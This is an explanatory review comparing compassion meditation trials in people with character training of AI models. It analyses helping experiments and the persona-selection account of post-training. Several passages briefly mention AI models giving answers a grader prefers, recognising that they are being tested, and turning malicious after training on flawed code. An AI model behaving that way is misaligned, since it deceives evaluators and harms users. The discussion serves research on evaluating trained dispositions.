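# Do trained prosocial dispositions generalize and persist? Evidence from compassion training in people and character training in AI models

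## What are compassion training and character training, and why compare them?

Compassion training consists of courses, mostly made up of meditation, that aim to strengthen people's concern for the suffering of others and their wish to relieve it. Character training is a stage in making an AI assistant. Developers take a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and train it further so that it acts with certain traits, such as honesty or care for the user. Psychologists have been testing compassion courses for about twenty years, while character training has existed for only a few. In both cases, people try to instil a good disposition and then have to find out whether they succeeded.

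### Inside a compassion course

A typical example is Compassion Cultivation Training, which Thupten Jinpa, a scholar from the Tibetan monastic tradition, developed at Stanford University in 2009 with a group of psychologists and scientists. The eight-week course follows a manual. In a Danish trial, *Effect of a Compassion Cultivation Training Program for Caregivers*, people looking after someone with a mental illness met for two hours a week. Sessions combined class discussion, meditation, exercises in pairs and some teaching on the psychology and neuroscience of compassion. At home, participants were to meditate for 20 to 25 minutes a day using online recordings, and they received informal exercises for daily life in a weekly email. Stanford's compassion centre, CCARE, tells prospective students that the daily meditations are the most important work between classes.

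The Schwartz Center, a healthcare nonprofit, outlines the course week by week in its syllabus, *Compassion Cultivation Training*. Participants first learn to settle and focus the mind. They then practise loving-kindness and compassion for a loved one in week 2 and for themselves in weeks 3 and 4. Week 5 covers what all people have in common, and week 6 covers compassion for others in general. The last two weeks cover "active compassion" and a daily practice that combines the earlier steps.

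Loving-kindness meditation is the practice of wishing a series of people well, and compassion meditation is the practice of wishing for their suffering to end. *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior* (Weng, Fox and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual method, in which the meditator pictures someone, attends to sensations in the body and repeats phrases such as "May you be free from suffering". The meditator starts with a loved one or themselves, then moves on to a stranger, a "difficult" person with whom they are in conflict, and finally everybody. Loved ones often come early because it is easier to feel compassion for them. To help with harder cases, participants in a four-week programme tested in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* heard a suffering person's life story, imagined what that person might be going through,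 and sometimes pictured the person as a small child.

Compassion training courses differ in order and length. Cognitively-Based Compassion Training, which Lobsang Tenzin Negi designed at Emory University, draws on Tibetan "mind-training" techniques. *Effects of mindful-attention and compassion meditation training on amygdala response* describes how participants first train their attention, then use it to cultivate states such as equanimity towards all beings and affection for others. A school version in *Longitudinal effects of compassion training on emotion regulation and prosocial moral development* has eight 45-minute lessons, which start with the pupils themselves, then move to people they know and finally to people they do not. The trials that Weng and colleagues reviewed or ran range from six hours of training in a single day to sixteen hours over eight weeks.

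In the widening circle, participants practise the feeling where it is easy and then extend it to where it is hard, which amounts to a theory of how the disposition should spread. But for most of the course, they only imagine the stranger and the difficult person. They practise with real people mainly in paired exercises and homework, such as the "real-world practice assignments" in CCARE's *8-Week Compassion Course*. A graduate who gives money or time to an actual stranger has therefore gone somewhat beyond what they practised in most sessions.

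### How developers train a character

An AI assistant begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it to reply as one particular character, the helpful assistant that users meet. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the main methods of this stage, called post-training: fine-tuning on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification.

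Character training uses the same methods to train traits. It has four basic steps. First, the developer writes down what the model should be like. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model spec. Second, the developer prepares training material, usually conversations in which an assistant acts as the document describes. In Open Character Training, a published recipe, a stronger model given the constitution writes the examples. Third, the developer adjusts the model. In fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a person or another model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Fourth, the developer evaluates the result with questions about values, conversations that try to get the model to break character, or tasks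 to carry out.

The training material can be statements or stories as well as conversations. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When the researchers then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of it doing so. Developers can use this effect on purpose. For example, Anthropic has trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, during midtraining, the phase after pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant.

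Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes the company's attempts to shape its models' traits as "more of an art than a science". There is also some doubt about what counts as part of a model's character. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) defines character as a set of stable behavioural dispositions that shapes how an agent handles ethically significant situations, and it includes the instructions and filters around a model. That definition is too broad for testing whether training worked. If a model behaves kindly only while a hidden instruction tells it to, the kindness comes from the instruction, so the evaluator has to remove such instructions to see what the training did.

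### Four claims that sound like one

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes John Doris's two requirements for a "global" character trait, consistency and stability. A trait is consistent if it shows across widely varying situations that call for it, and stable if it shows repeatedly in similar ones. A temperate person shows stability by eating and drinking moderately in restaurants month after month, and consistency by doing the same at home, at parties and when alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of someone who tells her friends the truth but regularly lies to her parents and teachers, and so does not have the virtue of honesty.

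For a trained disposition, the corresponding terms are generalization and persistence. A disposition generalizes if it appears in situations unlike those it was trained in. It persists if it lasts over time, through later training, or under pressure, which is a stricter requirement than Doris's stability. People lose habits through disuse and competing habits, whereas a developer can overwrite a model's trait with an afternoon of further training.

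These terms let us separate a statement like "the training made the trainee more compassionate" into four claims, each needing its own evidence.

| Claim | A person after a course | A model after character training |
|---|---|---|
| The trainee says it has changed | Higher scores on a compassion questionnaire | Answers that describe the model as caring |
| It behaves differently in situations like the training | A kinder response in a partner exercise like those in class | Kinder replies in chats like the example conversations |
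| It behaves differently elsewhere | Money or time for a stranger, outside the course | Considerate conduct while using tools on a long task |
| It stays changed | The same help a year later | The same conduct after more fine-tuning, or when a user pushes against it |

A positive result in one row does not imply a positive result in the row below it. The top row is the easiest to fill and the easiest to get wrong. Weng and colleagues note that measures of compassion are highly susceptible to demand characteristics, the cues that tell participants what the researchers hope to find, because compassion is socially desirable. They add that people in helping studies often report a wish to help but never have to act on it. A model's training material may also contain the sentences it later uses to describe itself, so a glowing self-description may be recitation. The Pangolin result shows that learned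 descriptions can also change conduct, at least when the conduct is as simple as switching languages, but it does not show whether they can make a model more honest under temptation.

### What one situation reveals about another

The worry that good conduct in one situation is a poor predictor of conduct in another is almost a century old. In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published a study comparing schoolchildren's honesty across different situations. The chapter *Moral Character* in Malle and Robbins's handbook of moral psychology (2025) reports that the correlation between any two situations was only about 0.20. A correlation of 1 would mean that the children kept the same order, from most to least honest, in both situations, and 0 would mean that their order in one didn't help predict their order in the other. At 0.20, behaviour in one situation accounts for 4 percent of the variation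 in the other.

Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, later used findings of this kind to argue for a general scepticism about character. They chose compassion as their test case because psychologists had studied helping so much. In one experiment they cited, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Seventy percent of those who were alone went to help, compared with 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. In another, 88 percent of people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 percent of those who had not, though that study has had replication problems. Harman and Doris denied that most people have broad character traits, but accepted that people have "local" ones tied to narrow kinds of situation.

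Some critics argue that the participants were weighing compassion against another virtue, such as trust in the other person's calm. Others doubt that laboratory results reflect how people behave elsewhere. Philpot and colleagues watched 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries and found that at least one person intervened in 91 percent of them. On average, though, fewer than four of the about sixteen people present intervened, so the typical bystander did not. The drop from 70 to 7 percent also shows only that the situation changes the average rate of helping. The same people might be more helpful than others in both situations. Settling that requires correlations between people's behavior in different situations, which is why the figure of 0.20 has mattered so much.

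That figure rises when each score combines several observations. If any two tests correlate at r, the total over k tests correlates with the total over k other such tests at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), a standard formula in psychological testing. With r = 0.20 and ten tests on each side, the result is 0.71. Single acts can therefore be weakly correlated even when people differ fairly reliably in the long run. Newer data show the same pattern. Meindl and colleagues, whose work the handbook chapter reviews, had students report on their own honesty, compassion and fairness over nine days. Reports from one moment correlated with reports from later the same day at 0.35 to 0.74, and reports from one half of the study correlated with those from the other half at 0.66 to 0.97. These are self-reports from ordinary student life, where one day is much like the next, so they are better evidence of stability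 than of consistency across very different situations. Bollich and colleagues instead had coders classify snippets of participants' speech, and still found correlations above 0.47.

The chapter concludes that radical scepticism about moral character no longer has good support, which seems right. The dispute has mostly subsided anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* reports that all mainstream parties now treat behaviour as the joint product of person and situation. The low correlation between situations still matters for anyone who trains dispositions, but in a narrower way. It means that a single test in a single setting is a poor guide to behaviour in the next setting, even when the trait is real. It does not show that training cannot spread, since a course could increase everyone's helping in every situation and leave the correlations as low as before.

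### Why set people and models side by side?

One reason to compare them is methodological, and it applies whatever a language model is. Trainers who test their own trainees can overestimate what the training achieved. Trainees may have learned what the trainer wants to hear, the test may resemble the exercises, or it may come too soon after them to show whether the effects last. Psychologists ran into these problems with meditators and devised remedies, such as comparison groups that do an equally engaging activity and games in which kindness costs the participant real money. A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason, perhaps more readily than a person, because training adjusts it towards answers that a grader prefers. It may also recognise that it is being tested. Comparison is easier for developers in one respect, because they can copy a model and train only one of the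 copies, whereas psychologists cannot assign the same person to both the course and the waiting list.

This argument doesn't require a model to be like a person inside. MacAskill and Davidson say that AI character need not resemble human character, and under their definition even a system that rigidly follows fixed rules has a character.

The other reason is substantive and contested. Language models learn from human writing, and they may learn from it which traits tend to occur together in people, for example that a person who is patient with children is probably also gentle with animals. If so, training one trait might also strengthen related traits, and what psychologists know about people would help predict what happens in models.

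### Are models enough like people?

Marks and colleagues make the fullest case for a resemblance. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, real and fictional, because it has to represent what people want in order to continue a story about them. If a man in the story gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself, for example, the model has to represent what both of them want. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, each training example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play. Similarly, training a model on code with hidden security flaws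 can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, but the effect disappears when the request in each example openly asks for flawed code.

Other work supports parts of this picture. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters, which contained no direct evidence about the Assistant, and the Assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled. This is close to a direct test, because nobody had shown the model how to answer a user. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) supports the picture less directly. It found that simple classifiers could read emotional content from the internal activity of both base models and finished assistants, and it argues that the tools of clinical psychology should therefore transfer to models. The finding suggests that post-training works on emotional representations already present in the base model. But a system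 can represent grief accurately without being disposed to help people who are grieving, and compassion training aims to produce that disposition.

Another worry is that the Assistant, even if it comes from human personas, may be less coherent than a single person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's texts, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour. This is close to the view psychologists reached about people. But the paper also discusses the view that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, and that the result may be a patchwork with values nobody intended. Such an assistant could be kind in the contexts that came from kind writers and indifferent elsewhere, and its average behaviour would not reveal the difference.

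*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects the comparison with upbringing. It argues that children are not blank slates. A child responds to kindness and to lectures about the golden rule because human brains have drives that make them respond that way, and even cruelty is a human trait in this sense. The Soviet attempt to raise a selfless New Man failed because those drives reasserted themselves. An AI has a different architecture and origin, so the same lessons should give it different values. The piece adds that training on human text does not help, because an AI can imitate a trait without having it, just as it can imitate a drunk person without becoming drunk.

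Both sides hold that the effect of training depends on what the learner already has, but they disagree about what a pretrained model has. Marks and colleagues hold that it has a large stock of human characters, which training needs as material. *If Anyone Builds It* holds that it has the ability to produce human-sounding text, with something unfamiliar underneath. The drunkenness example works well against the claim that models feel what they express. It is weaker against the claim that a trait will guide their behaviour, since that depends on how wide a range of situations the imitation covers. An imitation of kindness that held up in every setting, even after retraining and when kindness required a sacrifice, would be hard to distinguish from a disposition by the model's behaviour. If the kindness is only an imitation, the places to look for failures are unfamiliar situations and those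 where kindness requires a sacrifice.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They note that goal-directed behaviour can arise without a persona, since neural networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level from reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on. They also report an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message, so the Assistant was not the one speaking. The message said that a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and with the other result 1 percent of the time, whereas the base model, over many variants, typically gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had apparently changed more than how the Assistant character behaves.

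The resemblance may also fade. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training would give models more opportunity to learn ways of pursuing goals that are unrelated to human characters. Post-training grew a great deal during 2025, and they did not notice their account's predictions getting worse, but this is an impression from working with the models, and they report no measurements.

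## Does compassion training make people help at a cost to themselves?

Early studies of compassion training measured trainees' mood, their health and how warmly they felt towards others, but not whether they helped anyone. Four experiments published between 2011 and 2015 did measure helping, and in each the trained group helped more than the comparison group. But the groups were small and helping required little sacrifice. In one experiment the comparison activity may have made people less generous, and in another the training did not teach compassion.

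### The Zurich Prosocial Game

*Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game* (Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer, 2011) introduced a test of helping that people could take both before and after a course, in the form of a computer game that looks like a treasure hunt. Staged accidents, such as a stranger dropping pens, tend to work only once per person, and the usual economic games make it obvious that they test sharing.

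The player steers a character through a maze within a time limit, and each treasure is worth 0.50 Swiss francs, about 50 US cents at the time. Red and blue gates fall across the path, and the player carries a few keys of each colour. A second character heads for a different treasure by a separate route. Participants believe that someone at another European research institute is steering it, but the computer controls it. When the second character runs out of keys, the player can use one of their own to open its gate. The instructions never describe helping as the purpose of the game.

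One game has nine rounds, and in eight of them another player needs help. Those eight cover every combination of three conditions: whether the other player has already helped in that round, whether their character cries and sweats when stuck, and whether helping is costly. In a low-cost round, the helper loses only time. In a high-cost round, there is a 25 percent chance that the helper will later need the key they used to help and miss a treasure worth 0.50 francs. The expected loss is about 0.12 francs per high-cost round, so a player who helped in all four would give up about half a franc on average. The other player is new each round and cannot return the favour, which rules out helping as an investment. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*, a later study of strategic helping, had to add rounds in which the other player could repay.

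In a first experiment with 68 women, Leiberg and colleagues checked that helping in the game depends on the things that usually affect it. The women helped more when helping required little sacrifice, when the other player had helped them, and when the character showed distress. The effect of distress matters most for a test of compassion, but it was the least robust. In the second experiment, before any training, distress raised helping only in rounds where the other player had not helped first.

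That second experiment tested the training. One group of women spent a day, six hours in silence, learning loving-kindness meditation from an experienced teacher. The other group spent a day learning the method of loci, a technique for memorising lists by picturing each item at a point along a familiar route. The memory course is a good active control because it also involves an expert teacher and a lot of vivid mental imagery, but not concern for others. Both groups could keep practising until they played the game again, two to five days after the course. The analysis included 27 women in the compassion group and 32 in the memory group.

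The compassion and memory groups changed differently (p = .05). A difference that large would turn up about one time in twenty if the training had no effect. Helping rose in the compassion group (p = .04), but this result comes from a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would give about .08. Helping fell slightly in the memory group, which widened the difference between the groups, but that fall could easily be due to chance.

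Before training, the groups helped about equally often, both in rounds where helping required a small sacrifice and in rounds where it required a larger one. Afterwards, the compassion group helped more in both, with stronger evidence for the small sacrifices (p = .003) than for the larger ones (p = .03). Leiberg and colleagues assigned women to courses according to free places and the women's schedules rather than at random. This weakens both comparisons, because the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways.

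The women also played the dictator game, in which a person receives some money and decides how much to share with a stranger who has none. They received points worth 4.80 francs, and before training they gave away about a third. Neither group gave more after its course. Leiberg and colleagues suggest that people share in the dictator game out of fairness, whereas compassion drives helping in more emotional situations. As evidence, they note that women who reported more hours of compassion practice helped more, but only in rounds where they owed the other player nothing. But that correlation comes from 19 women and another one-sided test, at p = .05.

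The explanation also depends on how the games are classified. *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* (Feruglio, Panasiti and colleagues, 2022) classifies the dictator game, where compassion trainees did not give more, as a measure of altruism, and the redistribution game, where they did, as a measure of adherence to norms. A simpler reading of the Zurich result is that the effect did not carry over to another game in the same session, even though the recipient was again an unseen stranger.

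### Paying to correct an unfair split

The redistribution game comes from Weng, Fox and colleagues (2013), in *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering*. The participant watches one player, the dictator, give only $1 of their $10 to another, the victim, who has nothing. The participant has $5, can spend any part of it, and keeps the rest. Each dollar spent forces the dictator to give the victim two more. This narrows the $8 gap between them by $4, so spending $2 closes it.

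Weng and colleagues randomly assigned adults with no meditation experience to two weeks of audio-guided practice, 30 minutes a day. Half practised compassion meditation, and half practised reappraisal, a technique from cognitive therapy in which people recall an upsetting event and look for a less upsetting way to see it. Both practices train people to handle emotion, but only compassion meditation trains them to care about other people's emotions. Afterwards, the compassion group spent an average of $1.14 on the victim, compared with $0.62 in the reappraisal group, a medium-to-large effect (d = 0.65).

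These averages come from 41 people, 20 in one group and 21 in the other. Fifty-six had finished the training, but Weng and colleagues excluded 15 who said afterwards that they had not believed the other players were real. Those 15 were right, because the website had generated the unfair offer. Almost equal numbers were excluded from each group, so the exclusions probably did not create the difference. The doubters had not spent significantly less than the believers. Fifteen people are too few to show that doubters and believers behaved alike, but the result raises the possibility that some people spend money in such a game for reasons other than a victim's need.

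The timing of the test is a bigger problem. Participants played the game straight after a brain scan in which they had applied their training to 36 pictures, many of them of people in pain or distress. The compassion group had just been wishing for these people to be free of suffering, while the reappraisal group had been practising being less upset by them. Compassion courses are usually based on the assumption that repeatedly bringing about a passing state of compassion will gradually strengthen the trait (Mascaro, Florian and colleagues, 2020, *Ways of Knowing Compassion*). Because the game came minutes after the exercise, its results can't show whether the training had strengthened the trait or the exercise had only brought about the state. A single session in the scanner, with no training before it, might have had some of the same effect.

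Weng and colleagues did not have participants play before the training, either, so the gap could mean that compassion training made people more generous or that reappraisal training made them less so. They therefore compared both groups with 72 untrained people who had played a version of the game in an earlier study. They ranked all 113 people by how much they had given, from 1 for the least to 113 for the most. The average rank was 63.5 in the compassion group and 44.6 in the reappraisal group. The average across all 113 people is 57, which implies an average of about 58.8 for the untrained group. The compassion trainees thus ranked only a little above untrained people, and the reappraisal trainees ranked well below them.

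Weng and colleagues nevertheless concluded that compassion training had raised giving, after adjusting statistically for how much each person wanted to look good. They had reason to adjust, because the untrained people had played in a room with the other players, and the untrained people who cared more about looking good tended to give more. But the conclusion depends heavily on the adjustment, which moved the two groups' average ranks from about 64 and 59 to 99 and 28.

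A second analysis of the same trainees strengthens the doubt. Spending in the redistribution game both helps the victim and punishes the dictator, so Weng and colleagues reported in 2015 on two further games that separate these effects. In the helping game, where the dictator loses nothing, 13 compassion trainees spent an average of $1.14 and 17 reappraisal trainees spent $0.61. In the punishment game the groups did not differ. Compassion trainees gave about as much in the helping game as untrained people did (p = .36), while reappraisal trainees gave significantly less. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the trained groups seems to come from reappraisal reducing help. They call the finding preliminary because the helping game was added late in the study and always followed the redistribution game. Even so, reappraisal training may not be a neutral control, since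 practising detachment from one's own distress may itself affect helping.

### The waiting room

Psychologists Paul Condon and David DeSteno of Northeastern University worked with colleagues on a test that takes place before participants think the testing has begun. A participant enters a waiting area with three chairs, two of them occupied by people working for the experimenters, and sits in the third. A minute later, a woman arrives on crutches, wearing a large walking boot. She winces as she walks, sighs and leans against the wall. The people in the other two chairs ignore her, and the experimenters record whether the participant offers her the seat within two minutes.

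The two indifferent sitters make the test harder because they create a bystander situation like the one in the experiment Harman and Doris cited, where a passive stranger sharply reduced helping. To offer the seat, a participant has to give up some comfort and act differently from everyone else in the room.

The first experiment with this test involved 39 people from the Boston area, who were randomly assigned to either eight weeks of meditation classes or a waiting list. Ten of the 20 meditators (50 percent) gave up their seat, compared with 3 of the 19 people on the waiting list (16 percent). This is a large difference, but it would not have been statistically significant if two of the ten helpers had stayed seated. Another 26 people had dropped out before the training period ended.

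Comparing meditators with a waiting list also leaves several explanations open. The meditators had spent eight weeks in a group with a Tibetan Buddhist lama, who was also one of the researchers, and the people on the waiting list had not. A later meta-analysis, *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, found that meditation courses produced a significant increase in compassion only when the teacher was a co-author of the study. Such teachers may teach better, or they may pass on what the researchers hope to see. To argue against the second possibility, the researchers in Boston pointed out that some meditators had taken a compassion course and others a mindfulness course, which trained attention and did not discuss other people's suffering. Six of the 11 people in the compassion course gave up their seats, as did 4 of the 9 in the mindfulness course.

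With groups that small, the compassion course could have been a good deal better or worse than the mindfulness course without the difference showing in the results. If the result is taken at face value, people who never heard about compassion in class helped about as often, so neither eagerness to please a teacher of compassion nor the compassion exercises themselves can be the main explanation for the helping.

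Lim, Condon and DeSteno (2015), in *Mindfulness and Compassion*, repeated the test with better controls. They randomly assigned students to 14 short sessions over three weeks with either Headspace, an app that taught mindfulness in sessions of about 12 minutes, or Lumosity, an app with memory and attention games. This gave the control group a comparable activity and removed the charismatic teacher. Ten of the 27 meditators (37 percent) offered their seat, compared with 4 of the 29 controls (14 percent). The control rate is close to the 16 percent on the earlier waiting list, so the control activity does not appear to have lowered helping. The result is again fragile, because with one fewer helper among the meditators it would not have been statistically significant.

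To avoid demand characteristics, Lim and colleagues chose meditation sessions for this experiment that never mentioned compassion or loving-kindness. The experiment is good evidence that people can become more helpful without being coached in helpfulness, but it is only indirect evidence about compassion training. It also doesn't show what changed in the meditators. They were no better than the control group at recognising emotions in faces and voices. Lim and colleagues suggest that they may have paid more attention to everything around them, or been less absorbed in themselves. Someone who notices the crutches sooner may give up a seat out of good manners, without caring more about strangers than before.

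### The distance between training and test

A good result is stronger evidence of generalization the more the test differs from the training exercises. The differences that matter most here are who receives the help, whether participants know someone is observing their behavior, and what they give up to help.

| Test | Recipient | What participants knew | Cost of helping | Trained group compared with control |
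|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich Prosocial Game (Leiberg and colleagues) | Unseen stranger, new each round | They were in a study, supposedly playing for treasure | Time, or a 25% risk of losing 0.50 francs | Helping rose only in the trained group (one-sided p = .04) |
| Redistribution game (Weng and colleagues) | Unseen victim of an unfair split | They were in a study, supposedly unrelated to the training | Any part of $5 | $1.14 and $0.62 |
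| Waiting room, eight weeks of classes | Stranger in visible pain | They were waiting for a study to begin | A seat, for a few minutes | 50% and 16% |
| Waiting room, three weeks with an app (Lim and colleagues) | Stranger in visible pain | They were waiting for a study to begin | A seat, for a few minutes | 37% and 14% |

The recipient was a stranger in all four experiments. Compassion trainees already practise compassion for imagined strangers, so the games added only that the stranger was presented as real and that helping meant giving something up. A person the trainee dislikes would be a harder recipient. *Getting closer*, a randomized trial that compared compassion training with reappraisal and with Italian lessons, asked participants to name someone they disliked and did not use that person in the exercises. Compassion training increased how close participants felt to the disliked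 person, but the trial did not measure whether they would help that person. The nearest thing to a behavioural test is the 2015 punishment game. Although Weng's trainees had practised compassion for a difficult person, they were no more lenient than the reappraisal group towards a player who had behaved badly.

The experimenters in Zurich and Wisconsin took care to hide the purpose of their games. Leiberg's team advertised for people interested in mental training without mentioning compassion, and placed the game among several other tasks. Weng's team had participants sign a separate consent form for the game and left them alone to decide. Still, people playing a game on a laboratory computer know that researchers will look at the result, and those who have just finished a compassion course may guess what the researchers hope to find. The waiting room avoids this problem much better. Only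 one participant in the first waiting-room experiment expressed suspicion, while more than a quarter of those who played the redistribution game did not believe the other players were real.

The waiting room is also closer to ordinary life, because a person in pain is standing there. But each participant goes through it only once and either gives up the seat or does not, so the result depends on a few people. The Zurich game gives eight chances to help and can be repeated after the course, but it is still a game. Weng and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how behaviour in economic games relates to behaviour in everyday life.

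### Small payments and large sacrifices

Helping required little sacrifice in any of these tests. In the redistribution game, the compassion group spent 52 cents more than the reappraisal group, in a study that paid participants $165. The money was real, so this technically counts as costly helping, but it is weak evidence of what the same people would do if helping cost them a month's pay.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that someone helps whenever

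w × b + d > c

where b is the benefit to the other person, c is the cost to the helper, and w is the weight the helper gives to a stranger's gain compared with their own. The remaining term, d, covers every other reason to help, such as habit, politeness or a wish to please the experimenter. Compassion training is supposed to raise w. In a costly round of the Zurich game, c is only about 0.12 francs. A player who cared nothing for the stranger, with w at zero, would still help if those other reasons were worth 13 hundredths of a franc to them. A course that raised only d could therefore produce the same result as one that raised w. If helping cost 1,000 francs and brought the stranger 2,000, a few hundredths of a franc would make no difference, and only someone with a w of about a half or more would help.

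Leiberg and colleagues can largely rule out good mood as the explanation for the increase in helping, because mood also improved in the memory group and helping did not. It is harder to rule out that participants helped because they wanted to behave as someone who had taken compassion training should.

Training might also work on c, by making the money matter less. Feruglio and colleagues raise this possibility for all the games that pay participants. They cite studies in which meditation reduced cravings, and one in which experienced meditators' brains responded less strongly to unexpected rewards. Someone who finds money less tempting will give it away more easily, whether or not they care more about the person who gets it. The Zurich data are evidence against this as a full explanation. If money had lost its appeal, the compassion group should have given more in the dictator game too,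 and the training should have had a less clear effect in the rounds where helping took only time. The objection doesn't apply to the waiting-room results, since no money was involved, but it may still apply to the redistribution game.

In both Zurich experiments, players helped much less often when they risked a treasure worth only half a franc. The effect of training also varied with cost (p = .04), so there is no good reason to assume that it would stay the same if the stakes were a thousand times larger. Among the kinds of task that Feruglio and colleagues reviewed, results were least consistent for those that asked trainees to donate part of their earnings to charity. Some versions of the games have no monetary cost. In *Back to the future*, players of the Zurich game collected points that never turned into money, so they could lose only points and time by giving away a key.

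Small sacrifices are still worth studying, because most everyday help requires little, and a course that made its graduates twice as likely to offer a seat would do some good. But evidence about small favours should not be treated as evidence about prosocial behaviour in general. *Spreading positive change*, a review of meditation's benefits to society, concludes that short courses increase prosocial behaviour and that even a few minutes of practice can. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* agrees that compassion training promotes such behaviour, but warns against promises of results from a few minutes with an app or a weekend course. That warning is based mainly on measures of body awareness, which took six to nine months of practice to improve, so it does not contradict the helping experiments. A day or two weeks of training may be enough to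 change what people do with a spare key or half a dollar, but none of the four experiments tested whether it changes what they do when helping requires a large sacrifice.

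## Do people who report becoming kinder behave more kindly?

The easiest way to evaluate a compassion course is with a questionnaire, just as the easiest way to evaluate character training is to ask the language model about its values. The best evidence on how much to trust the answers comes from the ReSource Project, a nine-month study of meditation that Tania Singer led at the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig. Participants repeatedly filled in questionnaires about their own kindness and played games for real money, so the researchers could compare their self-reports with their choices. Trainees improved on both measures, but those who reported the most change were not the ones whose choices changed the most.

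### Three courses in different orders

The project enrolled 332 adults aged 20 to 55 and taught three courses, called modules. Each 13-week module began with a three-day retreat, followed by a weekly two-hour class and about half an hour of daily practice.

The Presence module trained attention. Participants focused on their breath or moved their attention through the body part by part. The Affect module trained compassion, gratitude and the acceptance of difficult emotions. Participants practised loving-kindness meditation and did a partner exercise in which one person described a difficult situation and a situation they were grateful for, while the other listened without commenting. The Perspective module trained people to understand their own thoughts and other people's. They practised observing their thoughts without judging them. In another partner exercise, one person retold a recent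 event from the viewpoint of one of their "inner parts", such as an inner clown, and the other tried to work out which part it was.

One cohort of 80 people took Presence, then Affect, then Perspective. A second cohort of 81 took Presence, then Perspective, then Affect. A third cohort of 81 took only Affect. Another 90 people had no training but took the same tests at similar intervals. The researchers matched the groups on age, income, intelligence and many self-reported traits, but recruited the Affect-only cohort and two thirds of the untrained group about a year after the rest. Only 26 people dropped out.

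The modules had the same format and took the same time, so each is a comparison for the other two. If a friendly teacher and a weekly group were enough to make people generous, all three modules should make them generous. Hildebrandt, McCall and Singer (2017), in *Differential Effects of Attention-, Compassion-, and Socio-Cognitively Based Mental Practices on Self-Reports*, report that the project told teachers of the Presence module not to allude to compassion. Ordinary mindfulness courses often mix attention exercises with advice about kindness, which makes it hard to tell which had an effect.

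### What the project counted as kindness

In *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018) combined eleven measures into three scores using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding measures that rise and fall together across people.

The altruism score averages six measures. Three come from games with supposed strangers: how much a person gives away in the dictator game, how much they entrust to another player who may keep it, and how often they help in the Zurich Prosocial Game. The fourth is how much of 50 euros they donate to charities. The last two are hypothetical choices about dividing money with other people. A second score, norm enforcement, measures how much people pay to punish a player who shares too little. The third score comes from three questionnaires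 about helpfulness, empathy and the readiness to put one's own advantage above morality.

So the altruism score is not purely a measure of behaviour. The six measures have equal weight, so a third of the score comes from choices that cost nothing. The sums in the games were small, with each unit of game money worth 10 cents. The donation task involved more money. Participants made eight decisions about the 50 euros, and the researchers carried out one of them, chosen at random.

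### Does the test measure the same thing after training?

Training can change how people use a questionnaire. Someone who has studied compassion for three months may set a higher standard for it and rate themselves lower, even if they behave more kindly than before. Researchers therefore check for measurement invariance before comparing scores over time, meaning that the questionnaire relates to the underlying trait in the same way each time people take it.

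A simple model of a person's score on one measure is

score = a + b × trait + error

Here b is how strongly the measure responds to the trait, and a is the score of someone whose trait level is zero. A bathroom scale with the wrong b might show a gain of two kilos when a person has gained one. With the wrong a, it might show two kilos when empty. Researchers first check whether the same measures belong together each time, then whether each b stays the same, and then whether each a does. Unless all three hold, a higher average score may not mean that people have more of the trait.

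Böckler and colleagues tested their model in steps, holding more of it constant at each step and checking how much worse it fit the data. They used a fit index on which 0.90 counts as adequate, and accepted a drop of up to 0.01 per step. The index went from 0.930 to 0.928 to 0.919, so the model passed. Because the sample was small for so complex a model, they also ran a second version, in which the last step lowered the index by 0.012. They count this as a pass, though it is slightly over their own limit. The fit is good enough to make comparisons over time reasonable.

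But this check can't detect a bias that affects all the questionnaires together. If the training led people to describe themselves more favourably in general, their scores would all rise, just as if they had become kinder. The analysis also pooled trained and untrained participants, which would partly hide a change in how trainees alone used the scales.

### What changed after each module

The table gives each module's effect as the difference in change between trainees and the untrained group, in standard deviations (d).

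| Module | Altruism score | Self-reported prosociality |
|---|---|---|
| Presence (attention) | No significant effect | 0.27 |
| Affect (compassion) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
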